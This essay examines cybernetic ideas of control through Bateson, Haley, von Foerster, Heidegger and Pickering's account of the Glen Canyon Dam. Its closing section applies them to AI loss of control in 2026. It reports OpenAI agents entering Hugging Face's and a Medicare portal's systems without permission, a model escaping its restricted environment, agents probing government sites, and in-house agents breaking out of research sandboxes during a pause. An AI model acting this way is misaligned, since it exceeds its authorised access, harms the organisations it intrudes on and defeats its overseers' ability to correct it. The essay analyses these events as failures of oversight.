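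| Time | Insects if nobody sprays | Insects if the farmer sprays once |
|---|---|---|
| Just after spraying | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 year later | 1,000 | 300 |
| 2 years later | 1,000 | 900 |
| 3 years later | 1,000 | 2,700 |

For two years the farmer has good reason to think the spray worked. He can keep the numbers down by spraying every year, but only while each spraying kills at least two-thirds of the insects. If resistance reduces the share killed to 60%, the insects will increase by 20% a year even if he sprays every year.

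Bateson's forecasts were much too gloomy. He told the committee it was reasonably certain that all fish-eating birds were doomed, but herons and gulls have survived. He had himself followed only one arc of the circuit, from the poison to the birds, and underestimated how people might respond to the warnings.

Bateson also wrote that a "fantastic compulsion to save individual lives" had made world famine possible, and he described epidemics and famine as age-old correctives for overpopulation. This is the ugliest part of his argument, because a child with malaria is also part of the system, and her death is a correction only to someone who views the system from outside and ignores what she loses.

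### What the claim rules out

Bateson claimed that in any system whose parts act on one another through closed loops, no part can have unilateral control over the rest or over any other part. This is because each part's behaviour depends on what the other parts do and on the delayed effects of its own earlier actions.

Bateson thought "governor" was a misleading name for the device on a steam engine, because it responds to the engine's speed, which it has helped to produce. It also does not control the delay in the loop, which affects whether the engine's speed settles or oscillates. Bateson held that human governors have the same limits. Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, thought he could control German public opinion, but he needed spies to tell him what people made of his propaganda, and then had to adapt it to their reports.

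The claim is close to true by definition. If unilateral control means acting on something without being affected by it, then no part of a closed loop can have it. Control can still work within a loop. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees because it responds to the room, and Goebbels's spies may have made his propaganda more effective. The parts can also affect one another unequally. Suppose a foreman wants a 50-hour week and a worker wants 40. The worker's rent is due, so she gives up nine hours for every hour he gives up, and they agree on 49. Each has influenced the other, but the foreman has got nearly everything he wanted.

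Medicine is a hard case for Bateson, because acting on a short chain of causes often works. He conceded that some of its "tricks", such as the polio vaccine, were very valuable. His complaint was that research on a disease stops once doctors can cure or prevent it, so medicine becomes a bag of tricks with little understanding of the body as a whole. He also noted that parasites had become resistant to antibiotics. But a woman with pneumonia needs an antibiotic today, and the resistance it encourages may take years to appear and may harm other patients instead of her. That risk is a reason to prescribe antibiotics sparingly, but not to withhold one from her. A doctor or farmer needs to know how much damage a treatment will eventually cause, how soon and to whom, and they can't work that out from Bateson's general claim.

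Bateson's advice to planners also fits awkwardly with his claim that no part controls the whole. For a 1970 conference with New York City's planners, he wrote that a healthy system needs flexibility, which he defined as uncommitted potential for change. He compared such a system to an acrobat on a high wire, who has to be free to move his arms to stay up. Because people tend to use up any flexibility they find, Bateson thought that ecologists would need authority to preserve it, and that their recommendations on this point "must be tyrannical". He evidently believed that one part of a society could restrain the others, even if they would inevitably affect it in turn.

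### Haley and the myth of power

One of the best-known challenges to Bateson came from Jay Haley, who joined his research project in the early 1950s and became a leading family therapist. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Haley held that every relationship can be seen as an implicit struggle over who defines it. If a patient chats about the weather and the psychoanalyst asks why, the analyst has taken control by turning small talk into something to examine. Haley also thought people use symptoms to control relationships they can't control by other means, partly by claiming that the symptoms are involuntary.

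Bateson set out the opposite view in "Pathologies of Epistemology", a lecture to therapists that does not name Haley. He called power a myth, because people "in power" depend on information from outside and respond to events as much as they cause them. He suspected that the idea of power corrupts people, and that it most quickly corrupts those who believe in it. He admitted that the myth becomes self-validating to the extent that everybody believes it.

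Bateson had a point that expecting a struggle in therapy can create one. A therapist who expects a struggle may treat a patient's tears as a tactic, and a patient who notices this may start to use tactics. But some power does not depend on what anyone believes. A patient on a locked ward is confined even if they stop believing in power. In the same lecture, Bateson said that people who believe in control put those they blame in jails and mental hospitals.

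Calling power a myth can also hide who is being harmed. Bateson thought it arrogant for members of a troubled family to blame one another or themselves, because blame assumes that one person has total power over the family. Suppose a husband hits his wife when she criticises him, she keeps quiet for a while, and he hits her again when she next speaks up. A therapist can accurately describe this as a loop, and the description may help predict the next attack, but it does not make the two equally responsible. The husband is to blame if he could have stopped himself from hitting her, which requires much less than total power. A therapist who discourages blame here may leave the wife in danger.

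Family therapists have continued the dispute between Bateson and Haley over power, and neither side has won outright. The essay *Theorizing about power* holds that the field at first censored the concept of power, as part of Bateson's legacy, and that even later critics framed their challenges around his position. It turns instead to the French philosopher Michel Foucault. Carr (2011), in *Power and influence in systemic consultation*, offered seven propositions on the issues raised by the dispute and discussed their clinical and ethical implications. Palmer, in *Gregory Bateson, Fourfold Vision and the Myth of Power*, builds on Bateson in writing about power in therapy, supervision and training. Psychotherapy Networker's *Behind the One-Way Mirror* says that Haley's name has probably started more arguments about therapy than anyone else's.

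### The observer inside the loop

The cybernetician Heinz von Foerster applied circularity to the people who study circular systems. In 1974, he distinguished first-order cybernetics, the study of observed systems, from second-order cybernetics, the study of observing systems, as Mick Ashby recounts in *Problems with Abstract Observers and Advantages of a Model-Centric Paradigm*.

Von Foerster (1991), in *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, told a congress of family therapists in Paris that a complete theory of the brain must account for its own writing, since only someone with a brain can write one. Cyberneticians, he argued, must likewise account for their own activity. He rejected the principle that an observer's properties must stay out of the description, because there would be no description without the observer's ability to observe and describe. He was attacking a crude version of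 objectivity, as he partly acknowledged. Scientists often study their own effect on their results, and Wiener had allowed for the tracking crew's errors in his predictor.

An observer can be inside the loop in two ways. Observers can change what they study, as the planning office did when it announced its wheat forecast. They also choose what to measure and what to call it. The engineers in Chile treated absence from work as a sign of "social unease", and that label might have affected how an official responded to a factory where workers had influenza. Under second-order cybernetics, the engineers are responsible for the label as well as the accuracy of the figures.

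Von Foerster made this a matter of responsibility. People who think they stand apart from the world tell others "Thou shalt", whereas people who see themselves as part of it can only say "I shall". He also distinguished questions that a framework has already settled, such as whether 3,396,714 is divisible by 2, from questions that people have to decide for themselves. Similarly, a compass can show whether a ship is on its chosen course, but people have to decide where the ship ought to go. Von Foerster criticised hierarchies in which everyone can claim to have followed orders, and politicians who say they have no choice.

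Bateson used circularity to argue against blaming any one member of a family, whereas von Foerster used it to argue that each person in the loop is responsible for what he or she does there. Von Foerster's version deals better with a violent husband, because the husband can't excuse his violence by describing the loop.

### Increasing the number of choices

Von Foerster's best-known advice, as Pangaro quotes it in *Invitation to Recursioning Heinz von Foerster*, is "Act always so as to increase the number of choices." This sounds like a command to other people, which his own distinction between "Thou shalt" and "I shall" rules out. According to a correspondent cited by the Cybernetics Society, von Foerster later changed it to "I always try to act so as to increase the number of choices."

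Ashby's law leaves open whether someone who steers should learn more responses or restrict what the other side can do. Von Foerster's advice to increase the number of choices favors learning more responses. A landlord follows it when he learns more remedies for his tenants' complaints, but not when he forbids some of the complaints in the lease, because that takes choices away from the tenants.

More options are not always better. Wiener's railway signalman would have more options if engineers removed the interlocks that stop him from sending two trains onto the same track. The blog post *happy 105th birthday heinz* (2016) avoids this problem by explaining that von Foerster meant viable alternatives that suit the situation. But someone has to judge which alternatives are viable, and people often disagree about that. His advice also helps little when one person's choices reduce another's.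 For example, a farmer who sprays his fields may be able to grow more kinds of crop, but the spray may kill a neighbouring beekeeper's bees.

Sweeting similarly argues in *Undeciding the Decidable* that von Foerster's approach offers limited help with conflict, inequality or the need for collective action. He suggests reading the advice as a call to increase the number of decisions people make, not the number of options they choose between. His example is a professional code. Members are normally responsible for following the code but not for what it says, whereas its writers must decide whom it covers and which values come first. To "undecide" the code means treating its contents as open to decision again.

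This requires more of whoever is steering. The transport authority that closed the village's bus route could increase the number of options by offering a bicycle or a lift-sharing scheme as well as taxi vouchers. On Sweeting's reading, it would also have to reconsider the closure.

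## Two river dams: Heidegger against steering, Pickering for another kind

Bateson and von Foerster criticised people who steer a system as though they stood outside it. The German philosopher Martin Heidegger objected more fundamentally to seeing the world as something to steer at all. His best-known example is a power station on the Rhine. Seventy years later Pickering, who had found in Ashby's homeostat a way of getting along with the unknown, used a dam on the Colorado River to argue that people can manage a river without dominating it. He borrowed Heidegger's terms, though Heidegger probably would not have agreed with him.

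### A river on call

In his 1953 lecture *The Question Concerning Technology*, Heidegger began with the usual view that technology is a means to ends that people choose. He accepted this as correct, since it covers a jet aircraft as well as a sawmill. But people who think this way suppose that everything depends on handling the tool properly, and the more technology seems to slip out of their control, the more urgently they want to master it.

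Heidegger asked how things appear to people who live with a technology. A peasant who sowed a field left the seed to the forces of growth and watched over it, whereas modern agriculture treats the field as part of a food industry. A windmill turns when the wind blows and stores no energy, while a stockpile of coal keeps heat available for whenever a factory needs it.

Heidegger contrasted a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine with the old wooden bridge that had joined the river's banks for hundreds of years. The bridge left the river as it was. The plant uses the river's pressure to turn turbines and generate current for a network of cables. Heidegger said the river was dammed into the plant, rather than the plant built into the river, because the power station makes the river a supplier of water power. He accepted that the Rhine might still be a river in a landscape, but only as a sight that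 the holiday industry keeps ready for tour groups.

Heidegger called whatever stands ready in this way "standing-reserve". An airliner on a runway is an example, because every part of it has to be ready for take-off. "Enframing", in German *Gestell*, is his term for treating everything as a stock of resources to be ordered and used. It is not a machine, and nobody invented it. It applies to people too. A forester may walk the same paths as his grandfather, but he now works at the command of a timber industry that needs cellulose for paper. The paper goes to newspapers and magazines that supply the public with opinions.

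The contrast between old and new technology is less clear than Heidegger made it. Long before electricity, millers dammed streams and kept the water in ponds so that they could grind grain when they chose. Heidegger could reply that the miller did not see the whole valley as a stock of power. But then the difference lies in how far this way of seeing has spread, and he can no longer use the storing of energy to distinguish the windmill from the coal mine, as he did.

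### Steering and securing

After the Rhine example, Heidegger described a chain of operations in which people unlock the energy in nature, transform it, store it, distribute it and switch it about. Each operation depends on the others, so the chain needs constant steering, and the steering itself has to be secured against failure. He concluded in *Die Frage nach der Technik* (1953) that *Steuerung und Sicherung*, steering and securing, become the chief features of modern technology. The English translation uses "regulating and securing", which hides the link with the steersman after whom Wiener named his science.

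Heidegger later made the link himself. Vaughan (1995), in *Heidegger's Late Address on Art*, recounts that when the magazine *Der Spiegel* asked Heidegger in a 1966 interview what had taken the place of philosophy, he replied, "cybernetics". Polt (2015), in *A Heideggerian Critique of Cyberbeing*, explains Heidegger's reasoning. Philosophy had once opened up new fields of enquiry, but the sciences had taken over studying them. Cybernetics could coordinate all the sciences because it allows people to organise any kind of knowledge and steer any kind of object.

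As a forecast about academic subjects, this was wrong. Cybernetics soon broke up as a field, and universities still teach philosophy. But Heidegger was mainly describing a way of thinking, and he exaggerated little, since Rosenblueth and Wiener had already treated people and machines as the same kind of object for scientific study.

Heidegger gave a fuller account in a lecture in Athens in April 1967, which Vaughan quotes at length. He described feedback accurately and thought its circular regulation was the basic feature of the world as cybernetics pictures it. In this picture, the difference between living beings and automatic machines disappears because both process information. Human beings and their surroundings form the widest circuit. Polt adds that, for Heidegger, people remained a "disruptive factor" in this circuit because nobody could yet calculate what they would do. Biologists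 might change that by learning to control human genes.

### Why better feedback makes it worse

Wiener proposed more feedback as the remedy for rulers who send out orders and get no answers. Heidegger's reasoning suggests that this could increase domination rather than reduce it, because a response can enter a feedback loop only in a form that someone can measure and use.

Suppose a power station's turbines kill fish. After complaints, its operators install a counter and slow the turbines whenever more than fifty fish an hour swim past. Fewer fish die, and Wiener would say that the operators had learned to take notice of the river. On Heidegger's view, the fish had at least gone uncounted before, and the operators have now added them to the quantities that the plant keeps within limits. He described physics in similar terms in 1953, writing that nature must always report itself in some way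 that calculation can identify and must remain "orderable as a system of information".

Good feedback also makes people less likely to question whether they need a machine. They may ask when a plant keeps breaking down, but rarely when it corrects its own faults. The *Spiegel* interviewers pointed out that power plants were going up and people in industrial countries lived better than ever, and asked what was missing. Heidegger replied that everything was functioning, and that this was exactly what was uncanny. In Athens he made the same complaint about forecasters, who he thought only prolong the present. According to Polt, Heidegger agreed with the philosopher Hannah Arendt that calculating the future in this way abolishes the real future, which comes towards people and not from them.

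Nobody can escape this by deciding to because, as Polt puts it, an act of will would only continue the effort to control. Heidegger recommended reflection and hoped art might help. Friedrich Hölderlin's hymn "The Rhine", for instance, presents the river without treating it as a resource. Heidegger did not ask people to curse technology as the work of the devil or to pull down the power station.

His argument contains a good warning about measurement. Operators who count only fish will not notice the frogs, and people may conclude from an accurate fish count that the river is well looked after. But the fish are better off with the counter than without it. If the second plant is no better than the first under Heidegger's theory, or even worse, then the theory is about something other than harm to rivers.

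Heidegger also wrote as though nobody in particular gave the orders. Vaughan explains this by contrasting the ironworks of the Industrial Revolution, whose owners wanted power for themselves, with later technology, which Heidegger thought mobilises everyone to increase the power of the system. Yet a dam has owners and customers, and often people whose land lies under the reservoir. Wiener's suspicion that there are people behind the governing machine is more useful here, because one can find out who they are.

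### What the Colorado lost

Pickering (2025), in *Cybernetics in the Anthropocene*, presents the Glen Canyon Dam as an example of both bad and good steering. The essay draws on his book *Acting with the World*, published the same year. He takes from Bateson the idea that successful tricks such as DDT have unwelcome effects elsewhere, and calls these effects "performative excess". He thinks that global warming and species extinction necessarily accompany people's mastery of nature, so the harm grows as the mastery does.

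The dam, completed in 1963 upstream of the Grand Canyon, did what its builders intended. It created Lake Powell and generated electricity reliably. But it also drastically reduced the sediment the river carried downstream. Sandbanks eroded, native plants and fish came under threat, and alien species moved in.

Pickering says people must expect this from an exceedingly complex system. His argument is only partly convincing, because the loss of sand was fairly predictable. Sand carried by a river settles in still water, so a reservoir traps most of it. It was much harder to foresee which plants and fish would suffer and what would replace them. The dam's builders were more like the people Bateson describes, who follow only one arc of a circuit, in this case from the river to the electricity, than like people facing something nobody could have known.

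### Floods on purpose

In 1983 an emergency forced the dam's operators to release a large quantity of water from Lake Powell. The flood rebuilt sandbanks and recreated habitats downstream, although the improvement did not last. It led to a deliberate experiment, the Glen Canyon Adaptive Management Program. From time to time the operators opened the dam's floodgates, monitored the effects downstream, and adjusted the next flood based on the results. Each flood rebuilt sandbanks, which then eroded again.

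Two rivers, the Paria and the Little Colorado, join the Colorado below the dam and still bring it sediment, especially after heavy rain. The operators next began to time their floods to these periods, so that the water from Lake Powell would have more sand to carry, and this became part of the dam's operating rules. Releases have continued, including in the springs of 2021 and 2023.

Some invented figures illustrate what such a programme can achieve. Suppose that half the sand on the banks washes away between floods, that an ordinary flood adds 20 units, and that a flood timed to the tributaries adds 60.

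| Flood | Ordinary floods: sand just after, and just before the next | Timed floods: sand just after, and just before the next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, then 10 | 60, then 30 |
| 2 | 30, then 15 | 90, then 45 |
| 3 | 35, then 17.5 | 105, then 52.5 |
| 4 | 37.5, then 18.8 | 112.5, then 56.3 |

With ordinary floods, the banks eventually swing between 40 units and 20. With timed floods, they swing between 120 and 60. Erosion never stops, but each flood replaces the sand lost since the last one, so the banks stay within a fixed range, much as a helmsman in a steady side wind can hold a ship a fixed distance off course. If the floods stop, the banks lose half their sand in every interval. The figures also assume that each flood has as much fresh sand to move as the one before. The tributaries matter because, if the floods only moved sand already on the riverbed, each might have less to move.

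Anyone judging the real programme would need to know how much sand is left just before the next flood, because in this example a survey taken just after a flood makes the results look twice as good. Pickering's essay gives no volumes of sand or numbers of fish. He supports his statement that the new rules "worked" with one phrase from a 2019 web page of the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dam. As he quotes it, the rules succeeded in "rebuilding [and maintaining] beaches, sandbars and other environmental resources", where the bracketed words are his own addition.

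Those two words are the more doubtful half of the claim, since Pickering also says that the damage kept reappearing between floods. An agency's description of its own programme is not independent evidence either. Pickering writes at one point that the operators have restored the ecosystem "to a degree at least" and at another that they have been successful in restoring it. His evidence fits the more cautious statement better. It gives good reason to think that artificial floods rebuild sandbanks for a while, but it does not establish that the native fish and plants have recovered.

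### Acting on and acting with

Pickering describes building the dam as acting on nature, because people decided what they wanted from the river and imposed it, whatever else might follow. He describes the artificial floods as acting with nature, because the operators tried to find out what the river would do and adapted to it. They release water, the river and its banks respond, and the operators do something different next time. Pickering calls this back and forth a "dance of agency". In his account, acting on nature is Heidegger's enframing, and acting with nature is *poiesis*, the Greek word for making or bringing forth.

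He also compares the operators to Ashby's homeostats. This makes the homeostat sound more capable than it was. It relied on random trials, whereas the operators monitor and model the river and had a physical reason to expect more sand after rain.

Pickering gives models a modest role, as "revisable guides to seeing in the dark". He quotes Kai Lee, a pioneer of adaptive management, who wrote that "surprise is unexceptional" and that predictions often go wrong. Beer had similarly said that plans should be "continuously aborting", meaning that people should keep checking them and change or drop the ones that fail. This advice is sensible even if one rejects Pickering's philosophy, and many dams might have done less damage if their owners had followed it.

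Heidegger used *poiesis* differently, and his examples are a silversmith making a chalice and, in the highest sense, a blossom opening by itself. The Glen Canyon programme stores water, releases it on a schedule, measures the result and adjusts the schedule, which comes very close to his description of steering and securing. On his account, the operators have extended enframing from the turbines to the sandbanks and even to the rain over the Paria.

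This probably wouldn't trouble Pickering much. He complains that Bateson told people to think differently without saying what they should do, and the same complaint applies to Heidegger, whose lecture gives a dam operator no reason to open the floodgates or to keep them shut. Heidegger may also have left more room for gentle steering than his remarks on technology suggest. Polt, citing a seminar that Heidegger held with the philosopher Eugen Fink, asks whether steering has to involve coercion. But Polt is thinking of a destiny that guides a whole age without controlling it, which is very different from operating a dam. Pickering's distinction may still be a good one, but he can't rely on Heidegger to defend it.

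### What the river can change

The programme is an ordinary case of control by Wiener's definition of feedback. Its managers have a goal, monitor the river, compare the results with that goal, and decide on the next flood. The programme leaves the dam in place, with Lake Powell behind it.

People also chose the goal of the floods. Pickering says that the floods are a way of finding out "what nature wants to do", but by the 1980s the river was already carrying away its sandbanks and supporting alien species, which are as much a part of nature as the native ones. Whether people ought to prefer the native fish can't be settled by an experimental flood, which only shows what happens after a given release of water.

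Pickering describes what the floods reveal with the Chinese term *shi*, which he takes from François Jullien's book *The Propensity of Things*. It refers to the tendency of things to act one way rather than another. The term suits a river better than "wishes" does, because a river can have tendencies without wanting anything. But knowing a thing's tendencies is also useful to anyone who wants to dominate it. In the standard example, a general exploits the *shi* of a landscape so well that his enemy is helpless.

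People in his other cases also acted with nature while wanting a great deal from it, and they shaped the land to suit their own purposes. The Japanese farmer Masanobu Fukuoka developed a "do-nothing" method, without ploughing, weeding or chemicals, but only after years of trying out ways to spread straw and keep off sparrows and rodents. Aboriginal Australians lit frequent small fires that prevented large ones, and also used fire to encourage the animals they wanted and to control insects.

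Such cases differ from building a dam in how much people are prepared to change when they see the result. The table arranges some examples by this measure.

| What the response can change | Example |
|---|---|
| The next action | A thermostat sends more fuel to the furnace when the room is cold |
| The rule for acting | The dam's operators time their floods to the tributaries |
| The goal | After 1983, managers wanted sandbanks as well as electricity |
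| The structure that limits the choice of goals | Dutch engineers move dykes back from the Rhine |

On this view, "acting on" and "acting with" differ in degree. The Glen Canyon programme goes much further than a thermostat, and it has somewhat compromised the dam's original purpose, because water released through floodgates does not turn turbines. But the river's response has not so far led anyone to remove the dam.

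Pickering's best answer is that calculating differs in kind from exploring. Engineers can calculate how to build a dam, he says, but restoring the Colorado is a "wicked problem", which they cannot solve by calculation and have to approach by doing something and seeing what happens. The history supports him. In an ordinary control system, somebody has a goal and then uses feedback to reach it, but in 1983 the river did something unexpected, and seeing it happen gave people a goal they could pursue.

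This answer works well for 1983, but less well for the programme that followed. Once the operators had learned to wait for sediment from the tributaries, they wrote that lesson into the dam's rules. A rule that triggers a flood when enough sand has arrived is much like a thermostat's, so exploration had produced a control system. Pickering can fairly reply that the operators do not regard the rule as final and that a new surprise could send them back to experimenting. But then exploring and controlling are stages in the same work, and a manager may move back and forth between them. Whether that work amounts to domination depends on what the manager is willing to give up in doing it.

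In a talk in the summer of 2025, Pickering acknowledged that cybernetics "can be police-science", though he thought it could also be critical and constructive. He admitted that he did not know how to turn his alternative into a social reality. His Dutch example, which goes further than Glen Canyon, shows the difficulty. Under its Room for the River project, the Netherlands has removed or moved back some of the dykes along the Rhine so that the land can absorb minor floods. This meant giving up part of the aim of keeping the river off the land, and changing the structures that had enforced it.

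Farmers on the floodplain now live on raised platforms and move between these and the fields as the water rises and falls. Pickering admires this as a life in tune with the river, but he does not say who chose it. If the farmers agreed to the plan, they are acting with the Rhine, but if the government moved the dykes against their wishes, it may be acting with the river while acting on the farmers.

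## AI agents in 2026: what is lost when control is lost

The Dutch engineers who moved the dykes had years to see how the Rhine and the farmers responded. An AI agent can finish doing something its makers did not want before anyone looks. An agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task of many steps on its own, such as by writing code, running it and visiting websites. In the summer of 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got into other organisations' computers without permission.

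People usually call such events a loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer constrain an AI system. In their paper discussing Nyholm's doubts about control, Chin, Chiodo and two others propose a wider meaning, under which people can lose control even if every machine obeys.

### Setting goals and reaching them

Chin and colleagues complain that writers on loss of control rarely say what control is. They quote a typical definition by Somani and others at the research organisation RAND, which covers situations where human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI". Chin and colleagues instead define people as being in control if they can choose plausible goals that would not come about anyway, and can reliably reach them. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen anyway, or an honest lottery win, because luck is not reliable. A farmer who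 cannot cook will go hungry even if he manages his field well and has an excellent harvest.

Under this definition, constraining an AI system is neither enough for control nor always necessary. Suppose every AI system does exactly what its user asks, and thousands of users ask for fake evidence to use in court. Each user has constrained their system perfectly, but the courts can no longer reliably find out what happened. Chin and colleagues give courts swamped with fake evidence as a case in which people lose control without any AI gaining it. Conversely, people might keep control of their food supply even if they can't direct every AI system involved in it, just as passengers can reach their destination without flying the aircraft.

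Chin and colleagues list four requirements for control, which they explain with a delivery company and its truck drivers.

The company must be able to set goals and change them. If snow closes a road, it has to reroute the parcels, delay them or cancel the delivery.

It also needs a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. Chin and colleagues cite Conant and Ashby for the claim that the decision-maker must have a good model of its surroundings. Conant and Ashby's theorem proves less than that, but the claim is still sensible advice for a delivery company.

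The third requirement is Ashby's requisite variety, which means having enough different responses to meet the disturbances that arise. Chin and colleagues point out that timing matters as well as strength. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a year will fail however powerful the furnace is. They also distinguish intrinsic variety, what a system can do, from effective variety, what it will do in practice. A heater set never to run at full power has less effective variety than intrinsic variety.

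Finally, the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole where they overlap. The company needs its driver to want to arrive on time, but it does not matter whether he also wants to learn the guitar, provided he practises outside working hours.

The last two requirements can conflict. A company that fixes every turn keeps its drivers close to its plan, but it also stops them from avoiding a bridge they know will flood. Chin and colleagues borrow the term "control paradox" from the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci for cases in which an organisation has to give up some control at a lower level to keep it at a higher one. Beer met the same conflict when he tried to give plants autonomy while keeping the firm together. A union lets the drivers do more, so managers may see it as a source of misalignment, while the drivers see it as a way to reach their own goals. Chin and colleagues therefore hold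 that one must always ask who is in control and at what level.

The definition has a weakness when applied to domination. A prisoner who has stopped wanting to leave, and now wants only a second blanket that the guards always bring when he asks, sets an attainable goal and reliably achieves it. Chin and colleagues could answer that he has lost the ability to set goals in most of his life, which they count as a partial loss of control. But they let what counts as plausible depend on the circumstances and on whoever sets the goal. Their definition therefore makes it hard to distinguish someone who has adjusted sensibly to his situation from someone whose guards have taught him to want less.

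### Attunement instead of control

Some social theorists doubt that anyone can control a society. In *Autopoietic programs in an autopoietic ecology*, a self-published 2025 paper, Steven Watson and Erik Brezovec argued that political systems "defy managerial control" and behave more like turbulent ecologies than machines. According to Chin and colleagues, Watson and Brezovec called control a fantasy that is collapsing. The two held that an outsider can perturb a complex system but can't instruct it. They recommended "attunement", which means intervening in ways that work within the system's own logic.

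The argument comes from Niklas Luhmann, the sociologist whom Habermas opposed. Luhmann described social systems as autopoietic, a term from biology for systems that produce themselves through their own operations. According to *Mind the Gap!* (2023), which applies his theory to explanations of AI decisions, he held that no social system can steer another or determine what it does. A court, for example, sorts actions into legal and illegal. It does not consider how people feel about a ruling, although public outrage may eventually change what counts as legal.

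That example appears in *Don't worry about Generative AI. It's just part of our cyborg-like future*, a University of Cambridge article about another of Watson's papers. Watson, who studies AI and education, thinks chatbots are autopoietic too. They filter what people type by whether it "works" or "fails", and when users do something unexpected, the developers adjust the filter. He wants people to see AI as part of their growing entanglement with technology "[i]nstead of simply trying to control" it. The example counts against his view, because the developers change the program by instructing it from outside. He could count the developers as part of the system, but an outsider would still want to know which of them decides.

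Suppose a government wants courts to stop evicting tenants in winter. A minister's speech about hardship has no effect on the judges. The government then passes an act banning winter evictions, and the evictions stop. This is attunement, because the government put its wishes in the only form that courts recognise. But the government also had a goal, observed how courts reach decisions, and acted on that knowledge.

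Chin and colleagues make this reply in general terms, arguing that observing a system, shaping its conditions and perturbing it are very close to what they call indirect control, as when the delivery company offers its drivers a bonus for meeting a target. They think the two sides describe similar mechanisms, but that Watson and Brezovec emphasise what outsiders cannot do and their own paper emphasises what outsiders still can. They also make the practical argument that people who give up the word "control" lose a way of distinguishing situations they can steer from situations they can't, and people need that distinction to work out what they have lost to AI.

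This is a good reply, but it leaves open how often perturbing a complex system produces the intended result. Landlords might respond to the new act by evicting tenants in October. By Chin and colleagues' definition, the government is in control only if it reliably gets what it set out to get, but a definition can't settle whether it does. If complex systems usually respond in unwanted ways, then Watson and Brezovec are right about most of politics, whichever word we prefer.

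The reply also identifies a goal in attunement but doesn't address whose goal it is. A general who studies the landscape to trap an enemy is well attuned to it, and a manager who learns exactly which bonus will keep drivers from joining a union is well attuned to the drivers. Attunement is gentler than control only if the person practicing it is willing to change the goal in response to what they learn, as the managers of the Colorado River did when they began to want sandbanks as well as electricity.

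Watson's theory currently explains little about the moment when attunement fails. Loss of control is a kind of breakdown, and Watson admitted in *Contingency signals* (2025) that he had not formally developed this part of the theory. He was replying on a mailing list to a critic who said that the theory could not explain how systems end, and he agreed that breakdown needed more attention.

### Two incidents by their dates

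Two incidents in 2026 suggest how long the people responsible for an agent may take to learn what it has done. One was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The dates for this attack come from OpenAI's own technical report of August 2026. The other involved a restricted statistics portal of Medicare, the Australian public health insurance scheme run by the agency Services Australia. The starting date for this incident is the one Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The later dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which puts the access itself on 19 June because of the time difference.

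| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the incident began |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 0–2 |
| Hugging Face discloses the attack | 16 July | 5 |
| OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible | 20 July | 9 |
| An OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 18 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has an internal record of it | By 12 August | 55 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 84 |
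| The agency notices the email | 11 September | 85 |
| The Prime Minister's office hears of it | 19 September | 93 |

In both cases, the control loop failed first at sensing. Hugging Face, the victim, detected the attack and told the public about it four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. In Australia, nobody noticed the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that it might never have come to light if the company had not sent its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

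A controller that cannot sense a problem also cannot set goals for dealing with it. Services Australia would presumably have wanted to close the gap in its portal and find out what the agent had seen, but for 84 days it could not adopt either goal because it did not know there was a problem. OpenAI could have acted from 12 August at the latest, so from then on it had more control than the agency did.

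The next 29 days are a good example of the difference between intrinsic and effective variety. OpenAI could have sent an email on 12 August but did not send one until 10 September. Kwon told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had learned to inform people even when its information is incomplete. He said it "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner".

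As for alignment, the agents plainly did things OpenAI did not want. But the company's goals also conflicted with the agency's, because OpenAI wanted a full account before it spoke, and the agency needed an early warning more than a complete one. Fixing every fault in the agents would not have removed that conflict.

Wiener had warned in 1960 that a machine might act too fast for people to correct it in time. The Hugging Face attack bears him out. It ended on the third day, and OpenAI identified the agents as its own on the tenth. The agents would have had to work at less than a third of their speed for the attack to still be under way when OpenAI identified them. Other people might have stopped the attack without knowing whose agents they were, but OpenAI could not correct agents that it did not know were misbehaving.

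The Medicare case gives much less support to a warning about speed. An agent as slow as a human clerk would also have gone unnoticed, and about a third of the 84 days passed after OpenAI had its record, while people decided when to tell other people. A legal duty to report within, say, three days would have cut the total to 58 days. The Australian government is considering compulsory reporting of such incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome this.

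Speed still matters because fast machines leave more records than people can read. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of data for incidents like these. If all of it were plain text, at 2,000 characters a page, it would come to 25 trillion pages. Reading them in a year would take more than 200 million people, each reading a page a minute for eight hours a day, 250 days a year. The company uses AI models instead, on about 7,000 specialised chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. This is much quicker, but the company now depends on machines to find out what its machines have done, much as the landowner depends on his steward.

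### What a pause can repair

OpenAI twice paused the training of its most advanced models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its restricted environment. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported another pause in September, the second in three months.

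Accounts of the second pause differ. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, a Norwegian report, links it to agents that had exceeded their instructions on American government websites during the summer, and places the decision a few hours after OpenAI disclosed this on a Friday. OpenAI attributed the pause to a research model that had gained limited internet access. It said it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start on Sunday, 20 September. Both causes may have played a part.

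A pause gives people time to inspect a system that has stopped changing. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They succeeded in several ways, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying it then repaired software, tightened network restrictions and improved monitoring. Looking for errors before they can harm anyone else is better than waiting for them, which Conant and Ashby called a primitive form of regulation.

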